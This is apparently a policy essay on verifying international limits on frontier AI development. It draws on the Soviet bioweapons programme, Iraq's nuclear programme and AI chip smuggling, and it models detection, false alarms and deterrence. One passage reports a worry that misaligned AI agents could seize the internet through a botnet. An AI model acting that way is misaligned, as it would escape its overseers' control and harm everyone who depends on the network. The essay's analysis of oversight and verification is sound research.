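The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, along with a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of an order to start.

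American biological weapons work stopped while Soviet work expanded, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not cause the first change and probably did not cause the second. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, more than two years before anyone signed the convention. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and Leitenberg places the decision to expand it at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision less precisely, to between 1969 and 1971. However, Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to a treaty in 1971, so they may well have planned the expansion knowing that it would soon be illegal.

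Zilinskas identifies six reasons for the expansion, and most have nothing to do with the treaty. The old programme had institutions and supporters, and the country's civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover. Leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew they would get it if the work had a military purpose. The armed forces habitually copied Western technology, and their plans for war with the United States or China seemed to include a role for biological weapons. Finally, the government had a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

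The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, so Soviet leaders could sign it without expecting foreigners to visit their laboratories. The lack of inspections also made American compliance easier to doubt. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB had told them the United States was still developing biological weapons. Senior intelligence officials probably knew better, but regular inspections would have made the story harder to maintain.

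Inspectors might still have missed much of the programme, because a large part of it belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. They would have had the best chance of exposing the big production plants. Negotiators later tried and failed to add a verification system to the convention. War on the Rocks lists disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls among the causes.

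The ban itself also made the work more secret. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet government classified the programme even more highly than its nuclear weapons because the programme was about to become illegal. Very few officials were allowed to know about it, so few could object. Secrecy also made accidents harder to investigate. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat.

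Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after the director of a major Soviet facility defected in 1989, 17 years after the signing. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders or officials pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence, and Russia agreed to open its military biological sites. Negotiations over access collapsed in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

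The danger from Soviet biological weapons therefore grew under the convention. The convention may have discouraged other countries from starting programmes, but nobody can count the programmes it prevented. The Soviet case is strong evidence that a determined government can cheat on a ban without inspections, but much weaker evidence that bans cause the work they prohibit.

### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

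Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked whether the nuclear material a country had declared was still where it was supposed to be. They regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, counted the reactor fuel and found it all there.

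Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites that Iraq had not declared. They put much of their effort into separating uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and later abandoned. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into secret enrichment. The attack probably helped push the programme out of sight, although Iraq was already interested in nuclear weapons before it.

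The programme became known because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work soon afterwards.

Even the declared material was less secure than the clean inspection record suggested. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb. It hoped to finish before inspectors could respond, but the war interrupted it. Iraq disclosed the full plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The IAEA told the Security Council in 1997 that it had found no sign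 that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. The hidden programme had employed thousands of people for years without reaching its goal.

In May 1997, the IAEA's governing board responded to the failure by approving the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing inspection agreements. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of enriched uranium.

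This closed the most obvious gap. Inspectors now check that declared items are present and also look for evidence that the declaration is incomplete. With these powers, they could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha and taken samples, which might well have exposed the enrichment work.

Even after the reform, inspectors have no right to search an entire country. They need a reason to suspect an undeclared site, which often has to come from satellite images, intelligence or a defector. Work on a bomb's design may involve no nuclear material, in which case samples would not reveal it. Countries can also refuse the protocol or stop applying it, and those that most want to avoid better inspections are the most likely to do so. Syria had not adopted it when, in 2007, Israel destroyed what the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Iran stopped applying it in February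 2021.

### Smuggled AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later and again in April 2025. The controls are unilateral, so American officials have to track chips through companies in other countries.

Some of the trade first shifted to chips that the export controls allowed. Nvidia designed a less powerful chip, the H20, to comply, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington restricted that chip too. Buyers then had a stronger reason to turn to smugglers, and the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally in about three months.

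In April 2026, Epoch AI's researchers produced a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. They did this by estimating the flow from both ends.

One estimate of chip smuggling, made from the export side, started with allegations in indictments and news reports, discounted them for possible errors, and scaled up the result to include undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that investigators notice about a quarter of all smuggling, partly because similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud come to light. This share is very uncertain. The paper's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note puts the top at 60%. The method's median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

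At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips. They gave more weight to the first estimate when combining the two, but the combined median is still closer to the second because both estimates allow for a small chance of very large totals.

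The documented cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of the median estimate. Two cases account for about 250,000 of these, and in both it is unclear how many chips reached China. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and it is unclear whether the remaining 50,000 or so are in China.

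The documented total could therefore be too high even though much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true figure exceeds 300,000, though its own range implies slightly less confidence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI's figure for that year is close. The similarity is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

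C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that, according to Chinese procurement records, universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found trade records of 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS traced the ownership of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found possible ties to China.

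The 50 shipments would hold about 450 chips at the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid. The findings are good evidence that the smuggling routes exist and that some were still working in early 2026. But they are weak evidence of the total, which C4ADS thinks they almost certainly understate.

Smugglers have a strong financial incentive to continue. CNAS calculated that they probably earned about $140 million from three reported cases, compared with an annual enforcement budget of $55 million at the US agency responsible for the controls. Large orders do not always receive effective scrutiny. One order for 2,400 chips was big enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet it appears in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling.

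### How much the chip controls prevented

A leakage rate compares the number of smuggled chips with the number that China would have bought legally without the controls. There seems to be no good public estimate of the second number, but a rough calculation can show how much it matters.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. The world had about 20 million in total. The table is based on three assumed shares of that total, 15%, 20% and 30%, that China would have held without the controls, all of it legally. For each share, the table divides the number of smuggled chips by the legal supply that the controls would have prevented.

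| China's share without controls | Legal supply prevented | Leakage if 290,000 smuggled | Leakage if 660,000 smuggled | Leakage if 1.6 million smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.8 million | 16% | 37% | 89% |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 10% | 24% | 57% |
| 30% | 4.8 million | 6% | 14% | 33% |

The 660,000 smuggled chips could have reduced the controls' effect by more than a third or by only about a seventh. Even with smuggling on this scale, the controls may still have kept most of the restricted chips out of China.

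Prices are mixed evidence of how scarce the chips became. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests buyers had trouble getting them. But CNAS cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. CNAS also found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips, so Chinese developers still wanted American hardware and often had some.

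The table leaves out two other ways around the controls. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal when Epoch AI made its estimate. The controls also gave Chinese manufacturers a reason to make more chips, and the table treats all that production as if it would have happened anyway. Including either would raise the leakage rate.

Keeping chips out of China also does not necessarily reduce dangerous work worldwide. Nvidia could sell the chips to other customers, so the controls may have changed who owned them more than how many existed. That suits a government that wants to preserve its lead, but a pacing agreement would also have to restrict what the other customers did with the chips.

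### Where AI differs

The test ban reduced fallout because it moved tests underground, where rock and soil contain most of the radioactivity. Moving AI development to a secret site provides no such protection, because a dangerous model can still escape or be stolen. Secret AI development is also harder to detect. An underground test sends a tremor around the world, while the heat and network traffic from a training run mostly have to be observed nearby. Unlike a nuclear test, which is over in an instant, a training run produces a model that can be copied and used for years.

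Large-scale AI development should be easier to inspect than biological weapons work. Biologists can grow a pathogen from a small sample with ordinary industrial equipment, but frontier AI developers need thousands of chips that few factories can make. Small AI experiments and automated research are harder to inspect because, like biological weapons work, they look like legal work. Demand for AI is also likely to be stronger. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it thought they had little military use, and some Soviet officers had similar doubts about their own programme. Few governments doubt the military value of advanced AI, which could also bring enormous profits.

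Nuclear inspectors can base their checks on a fixed quantity because the amount of material a bomb needs hardly changes. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. AI inspectors could not rely on a fixed number of chips for long, because algorithms keep improving. Enriched uranium also leaves particles that a swab can pick up long afterwards, while a chip may keep no trace of an old calculation. Iraq had to admit inspectors after losing a war, but the United States and China could both refuse, and each would worry about what inspectors might learn.

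An AI agreement may also lack the political foundation that Cold War treaties had. According to War on the Rocks, some of those treaties rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. A country that hopes for a lasting lead in AI has not accepted a similar vulnerability.

Chip smuggling is the closest of these cases to AI because it involves the same hardware. But under a treaty, China would have to declare its imported chips, and a government that decided to cheat could hide far more of them than a dealer with a shell company could.

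## Judging an agreement from its inspection record

If inspectors visit data centres for five years and never find a violation, the parties may have given up dangerous work, or one of them may have hidden it well. Iraq had a clean inspection record until 1991. A clean record is still some evidence of compliance, but how strong it is depends on how likely a party was to hide a project in the first place and how likely the inspectors were to find it.

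### Empty searches and false alarms

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a hidden project before inspectors start looking, and that they would find 70% of such projects. In 100 cases like this, 20 have a hidden project, and the inspectors find 14 and miss six. They also find nothing in the 80 cases without a project. Six of the 86 cases where they find nothing therefore have a hidden project, so finding nothing lowers the chance of one from 20% to about 7%. If the inspectors would find only 30% of hidden projects, they would miss 14 of the 20, and finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 15% (14 in 94).

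With p for the initial chance of a project and d for the chance of detecting it, the formula is:

**chance after an empty search = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]**

Both numbers are hard to estimate. Governments could estimate d by asking a friendly country to hide a test cluster and sending inspectors to look for it, although a real cheat would probably try harder to hide one. The initial chance is a judgement about another government's intentions, and people who judge those intentions differently will draw different conclusions from the same record.

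This happened with the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Allan Krass describes the dispute in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm institute SIPRI. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance, and the Reagan administration emphatically rejected that assessment on the same evidence. In the example above, two officials could both reason correctly from an empty search with a 70% chance of detection and still disagree. One who started with a 5% suspicion would end below 2%, while one who started at 60% would still be at 31%.

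Inspectors can also raise false alarms. Suppose they do so in 5% of cases without a hidden project and find 70% of real projects. If the initial chance of a hidden project is 20%, 100 cases produce 14 correct alarms and four false ones, so an alarm means a 78% chance of a real project. If the initial chance is 2%, 1,000 cases contain 20 projects. Inspectors find 14 of them but raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 cases, so an alarm means a 22% chance of a real project.

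The inspectors are equally good in both examples. If nearly everyone keeps an agreement, most alarms will therefore be false, and the agreement's opponents can present them as violations. Krass warns that a system designed to guarantee detection would pick up so many ambiguities that it would undermine confidence in the treaty. One remedy is to require a second sign before accusing anyone. If the initial chance of a real project is 2%, alarms from two independent methods with these error rates raise it to 80%.

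### Methods that fail together

That last figure depends heavily on the methods being independent. If three methods, such as satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers, each found 60% of hidden projects and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss the same project only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But a government that took great care to hide a project could evade all three by putting it in a military tunnel with its own power supply and a small, loyal staff.

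The middle row of the table assumes that a quarter of hidden projects escape every method and that each method finds 80% of the rest, so each method still finds 60% of all hidden projects. The last column starts from a 20% chance of a hidden project and ignores false alarms.

| How the methods fail | Chance that all three miss | Chance of a hidden project after three empty searches |
|---|---|---|
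| Independently | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| A quarter of projects escape every method | 25.6% | 6.0% |
| Always together | 40% | 9.1% |

In the middle row, a fourth or fifth method would barely help, because the chance of a miss can't fall below 25% however many methods inspectors use. Repeating the same search every year has the same limit. If inspectors look in the wrong places every year, ten years without a finding are much less than ten times as reassuring as one.

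Advances in AI could also weaken several verification methods at once. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification says that indirect methods, such as measuring power use, are hard to make robust against a determined cheat, especially as algorithms and distributed training improve. With a more efficient algorithm, a developer can do the same work on a smaller cluster, which needs less electricity, cooling and staff.

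Inspectors should combine methods that have different weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that satellite images are useful partly because they do not depend on what a company chooses to publish. Chip sales records complement them because building a data center underground hides it from satellites but does not remove the chip sales from the manufacturer's accounts.

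### Catching a violation in time

No inspection system can find everything, so arms control negotiators adopted a less demanding standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Under this standard, inspectors may miss small violations and may find large ones late, as long as there is still time to respond. Krass concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that no other standard could keep a verification system working.

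The standard leaves room for argument about what is significant. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. An article in The Moscow Times (2010) argued that cheating would bring no strategic advantage, because either side could retaliate even if the other suddenly deployed hundreds of extra warheads. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) treated the same possibility, known as breakout, as a key flaw in the treaty's verification. The disagreement was more about whether a few hundred extra warheads would matter than about what inspectors could see.

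Large nuclear arsenals gave each side a margin for error. In AI, a country's margin is whatever it could still do after discovering that a rival had cheated. For detection to be in time, the following has to hold:

**time to detect + time to decide and act < time until the hidden work becomes dangerous**

The next table assumes that inspectors have a steady 70% chance each year of finding a hidden project and that governments need three months to confirm the finding and stop the work.

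| Time the project needs to become dangerous | Time left for finding it | Chance of finding it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33 months | 96% |
| 1 year | 9 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 26% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 10% |
| 3 months | None | 0% |

The quality of inspection is the same in every row. If better algorithms or automated research made a one-year project three times as fast, the chance of catching it in time would fall from 59% to 10%. The chances in the table are somewhat too high because it leaves out projects that escape every method.

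AI is advancing quickly enough for the lower rows to matter. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IFP says the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months, while Anthropic said in June that it doubles about every four. Between two annual inspections, that length would grow a little more than threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

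Governments will have more time to respond to a breach if they keep hidden clusters small, and they can respond faster if they plan ahead. War on the Rocks suggests that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. A joint technical secretariat would compare computing records with chip inventories and request access when the two did not match. Without a plan, the governments could easily spend three months arguing over whether the evidence was good enough.

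### Deterrence and enforcement

Inspection can also reduce dangerous work by discouraging governments from starting it. A government that weighs only its own gains and losses would cheat if:

**(1 − d) × gain from success > d × cost of being caught**

If a violation has a 70% chance of being detected, a penalty of a little under half the gain is enough to deter it. If the chance is 30%, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 times the gain. In AI the gain might be enormous. Anthropic warned in June that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and a government that expected the lead to be permanent might accept almost any economic sanction to get it.

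Threatening punishment may be less effective than making a hidden project likely to fail. Export controls and chip tracking do this by keeping such projects small and slow. They work even on a government that does not believe anyone would punish it.

The usual responses to arms control violations work badly for AI. The Congressional Research Service describes a sequence in which a country first asks for an explanation, then changes its own forces to offset the violation, and in the extreme case abandons the treaty. A country that discovered extra missiles could restore its security by building some of its own, but resuming AI development in response to a hidden project would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

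Military action is the other possibility. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has urged the United States to assess what intelligence would justify aggressive measures against Chinese AI infrastructure, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. The options range from espionage to bombing data centres, and Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate.

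False alarms make that danger worse. If a site had a 2% initial chance of hiding a project, a government that bombed it after a single alarm would hit an innocent site almost four times in five. The government would have to gather more evidence first, while any hidden project continued. A credible threat of force therefore depends on inspectors who can confirm a suspicion quickly.

Small violations are harder to deter. Krass found that verification discourages secret violations that matter militarily, but doesn't discourage countries from exploiting ambiguous rules or testing the limits in minor ways. An AI agreement would have many limits, and a company that repeatedly went slightly over them could gain a good deal without giving anyone a strong reason to retaliate.

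### Signs of reduction and displacement

Inspectors can learn more by tracing where resources went than by repeating visits that find no violations. Suppose a company says it has stopped using 100,000 chips for training. If it has, inspectors should be able to find all of those chips serving customers, running other permitted work or standing idle, and its researchers should have new jobs. The table lists five kinds of evidence that could distinguish reduction from displacement, with an innocent explanation for each warning sign.

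| Evidence | Sign of displacement | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip balances from before the agreement | Sales records contain more chips than owners declare | The missing chips broke or are still in transit |
| Movements of researchers | Leading researchers leave and nobody knows what they work on | They changed fields or joined a lawful secret project |
| Power use | A building steadily draws megawatts for no known purpose | It houses a cryptocurrency mine |
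| Unexpected capabilities | A country has better AI than its declared chips should allow | Its researchers found a more efficient method |
| Challenge inspections | A government refuses or delays a visit | The site holds unrelated military or commercial secrets |

Chip balances are probably the best of these, if the records predate the negotiations. A government that expects an agreement can hide chips in advance, but it cannot easily change a foreign factory's accounts. For chips made later, Plan A would register factories, buyers and data centres and require permission for resales. Astral Codex Ten compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies also register and submit to inspections. The comparison is a good answer to fears of a surveillance state, but pharmacies do not have to satisfy a rival power's inspectors.

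Researchers' movements are easy to notice but hard to interpret, because the agreement itself would cause many of them. People who can no longer train frontier models will look for other work and may stop publishing. Inspectors would learn more from a group that disappeared together, especially one with all the skills needed to train a model, than from the number of people who left.

Data on power use is more informative when combined with other records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes linking electricity data, job advertisements, satellite images and water records to find hidden construction or training. The post describes the idea as very raw. Apart from the satellite images, most of the public databases it names are American, so the method would work worst in countries that publish little data.

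A surprisingly capable model does not by itself show that a developer has hidden computing power, because more efficient training could also explain it. An inspector who estimated computing power from a model's quality might have suspected DeepSeek of having a hidden cluster in early 2025, when it came close to American models in some respects at a lower cost, as Amodei acknowledged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

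The absence of surprises is no more reliable, because a hidden project can keep its best model secret. A country could also submit a weaker model for testing, so MIRI wants evaluators to be able to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer trained or uses. Even then, MIRI says, AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

A government's response to a challenge inspection is evidence of compliance, as is what the inspectors find. Krass assumes that no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. A government that admits inspectors at once therefore either has nothing to hide at the site or believes they will not find what is hidden. A visit a month later reveals much less, because trucks can empty a site of chips within days. Krass regards a willingness to declare sites and accept regular inspectors as an excellent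 sign that a state intends to comply, although a state could open its declared sites and still have undeclared ones.

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. If each sign were three times as likely with a hidden project as without one, one sign would raise an initial 2% chance of a hidden project to about 6%, two signs to 16% and three to 36%. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. A lawful but secret military data centre would use a lot of power, recruit researchers who then stopped publishing, and turn inspectors away, so one lawful site could produce all three warning signs. Chip balances could help distinguish such a site from a hidden project, because a lawful site's chips should appear in the country's declared total even if inspectors are not allowed to enter the building.

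### How the four kinds of agreement compare

A requirement to declare large training runs leaves every project legal, so developers have little reason to hide one, and the initial chance of a hidden run should be low. If that chance were 2%, one search with a 70% chance of detecting a hidden run would lower it to about 0.6% if it found nothing. The number and size of the declared runs, rather than good compliance, would be the evidence of whether dangerous work had decreased.

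Late detection would also do less damage under this type of agreement, because the other parties would not have stopped their own development. A War on the Rocks article describes mutual warning as a weaker bargain than a cap but still useful, because it makes surprises less harmful.

Under a **compute cap**, inspectors can rely on chip balances and power use, since a serious breach requires hardware. Unexpected capabilities are poor evidence of a breach because developers may legally improve their methods. Krass argues that numerical limits are harder to verify than total bans, and a cap is a numerical limit. Large clusters stay busy under a cap, so inspectors have to distinguish a run just below the limit from one just above it. They also have less time to detect a breach under a low cap than under a high one, although a model trained just above a low cap would be less dangerous.

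Restrictions on research leave inspectors with the least evidence. A small experiment has almost no effect on chip balances or electricity use, so inspectors would depend on interviews, records of what AI systems were doing, and the movements of researchers. If they had only a 10% chance of finding forbidden research, an empty search would lower a 20% suspicion to about 18%. A Deep Cuts Commission paper on nuclear verification raises the question of who decides whether an activity is illegal. That question would be especially hard to answer here because nobody has yet precisely defined the forbidden research, and inspection does little to protect such an ambiguous rule.

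A **halt** makes some evidence clearer. If nobody may train a more capable model, any large training run is a violation, and a sudden improvement has fewer innocent explanations. Krass makes a similar argument for a complete freeze on nuclear weapons, but warns that the freeze loses this advantage once exceptions let states replace and modernise their weapons. The MIRI draft would let people run existing models and train small ones, so inspectors would still have to check legal work on the same chips.

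Krass also advises banning the testing of new weapons during development, because finding the weapons after deployment can be extremely difficult. AI negotiators have a similar reason to prevent large training runs rather than look for finished models, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy it. But if a halt fails, late detection does more harm than under the other agreements, because the parties that complied paused their own development while the hidden project caught up.

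A clean inspection record is most convincing for a duty to declare and least convincing for limits on research. An agreement that combined a cap on computing power with restrictions on research would need a separate judgement for each part, because inspectors could account for every chip and still know little about the experiments.

### Whether imperfect inspection is good enough

MIRI's researchers expect some chips and some research to escape inspection, but think inspection would be enough if leaders feared superintelligence enough to enforce the rules. Scher and colleagues assume in their draft that the parties do not trust each other. If leaders believed that a hidden project would probably kill everyone, including its owners, they would expect to gain less from cheating and would punish it more severely. Even a modest chance of detection might then be enough to deter cheating.

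The best reply is that frightened leaders with uncertain evidence would be under pressure to act on the first alarm, and if most countries were complying, most alarms would be false. The fear that makes the threat credible would also make an attack on an innocent country more likely, and that country might have nuclear weapons. MIRI's answer is more intrusive inspection, which should reduce the uncertainty. Krass thinks making inspection more intrusive is self-defeating beyond some point, though he was writing about governments that did not expect a violation to cause human extinction.

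The AI Futures Project prefers a slow agreement with open research. Its Plan A is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. The project calculates that a hidden effort with few chips would need more than a decade. That would exceed the top row of the table on timely detection, where even mediocre inspectors have many chances to succeed. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe, without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

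The plan also has a time limit. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and New START broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. Governments should therefore aim to get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

Critics can object that Plan A depends on governments acting at the right moment. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the project's researchers expects political support to grow as AI affects the world more. But hidden projects are more worrying when an agreement starts late, so governments may become willing to sign only once inspection has become less adequate. The researcher wants to seek an agreement as early as possible, including with the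 Trump administration.

Fist and colleagues, writing for IFP, don't think governments have to decide yet whether to pace AI research. They are not certain that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so they want the United States to prepare, and to restrict research only if it crosses agreed danger thresholds. Their recommendations include a consortium to develop verification technology, hardware on which to test it, and a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would also develop ways to monitor computing abroad without the other country's help. Testing the verification technology could replace guesses about the chance of detection with measurements, at least for declared sites.

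This approach could fail if research crosses the thresholds before the technology is ready, which the forecasts for both suggest might happen. The United States might then want to restrict research but have no reliable way to check whether China was doing the same. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to choose a course of action if progress stays exponential. It could reasonably answer that this risk is a reason to start preparing now, and that the preparations would be useful even if the danger never came.

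Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down. He would also protect models from theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A large lead would work like the surplus warheads under New START, because the United States could discover a violation late and still be ahead. Amodei thinks an international agreement to pause is unlikely, so his plan does not depend on one.

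Inspectors can enter Chinese data centres only if China agrees, and the policy that gives the United States its margin for error also gives China a reason to refuse. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. One answer has already come from the Global Times, which charged that the plan would "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

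Some cooperation has survived the rivalry, as Amodei's supporters can point out. TechRadar noted that Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI even as Washington strengthened a ban on Chinese companies. But that understanding includes no inspections, so it is weak evidence that China would accept inspections while the controls remained.

Sceptics doubt that inspection can ever be good enough. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, takes several of their arguments from Anthropic's own June report: training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, and earlier verification systems and the trust behind them took decades to build. Goldstein adds that China is unlikely to take part because it is determined to erase the American lead in computing power.

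A related objection is that weak inspection can be worse than none. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* describes the worst case as an agreement that restricts one country, is hard to verify, and leaves that country unable to stop a cheating party from benefiting. If leaders also overestimated what inspectors could detect, they would neglect other defences. Under an AI agreement, for example, a government might take several years of clean inspections as proof that nobody was cheating and stop preparing for a hidden project.

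The most persuasive reply to the sceptics is that inspectors only have to find the dangerous training runs in time, and those may need a great deal of hardware. The same Anthropic report says that once AI systems build their successors, the pace of progress will depend entirely on how much compute is available. If that is right, a project with few chips would fall behind or move slowly, which would give inspectors longer to find it. Goldstein also recognises that the chip supply chain is essential to enforcing a pause. This reply is much stronger if the agreement starts while dangerous AI still takes tens of thousands of chips than if it starts after a few hundred are enough.
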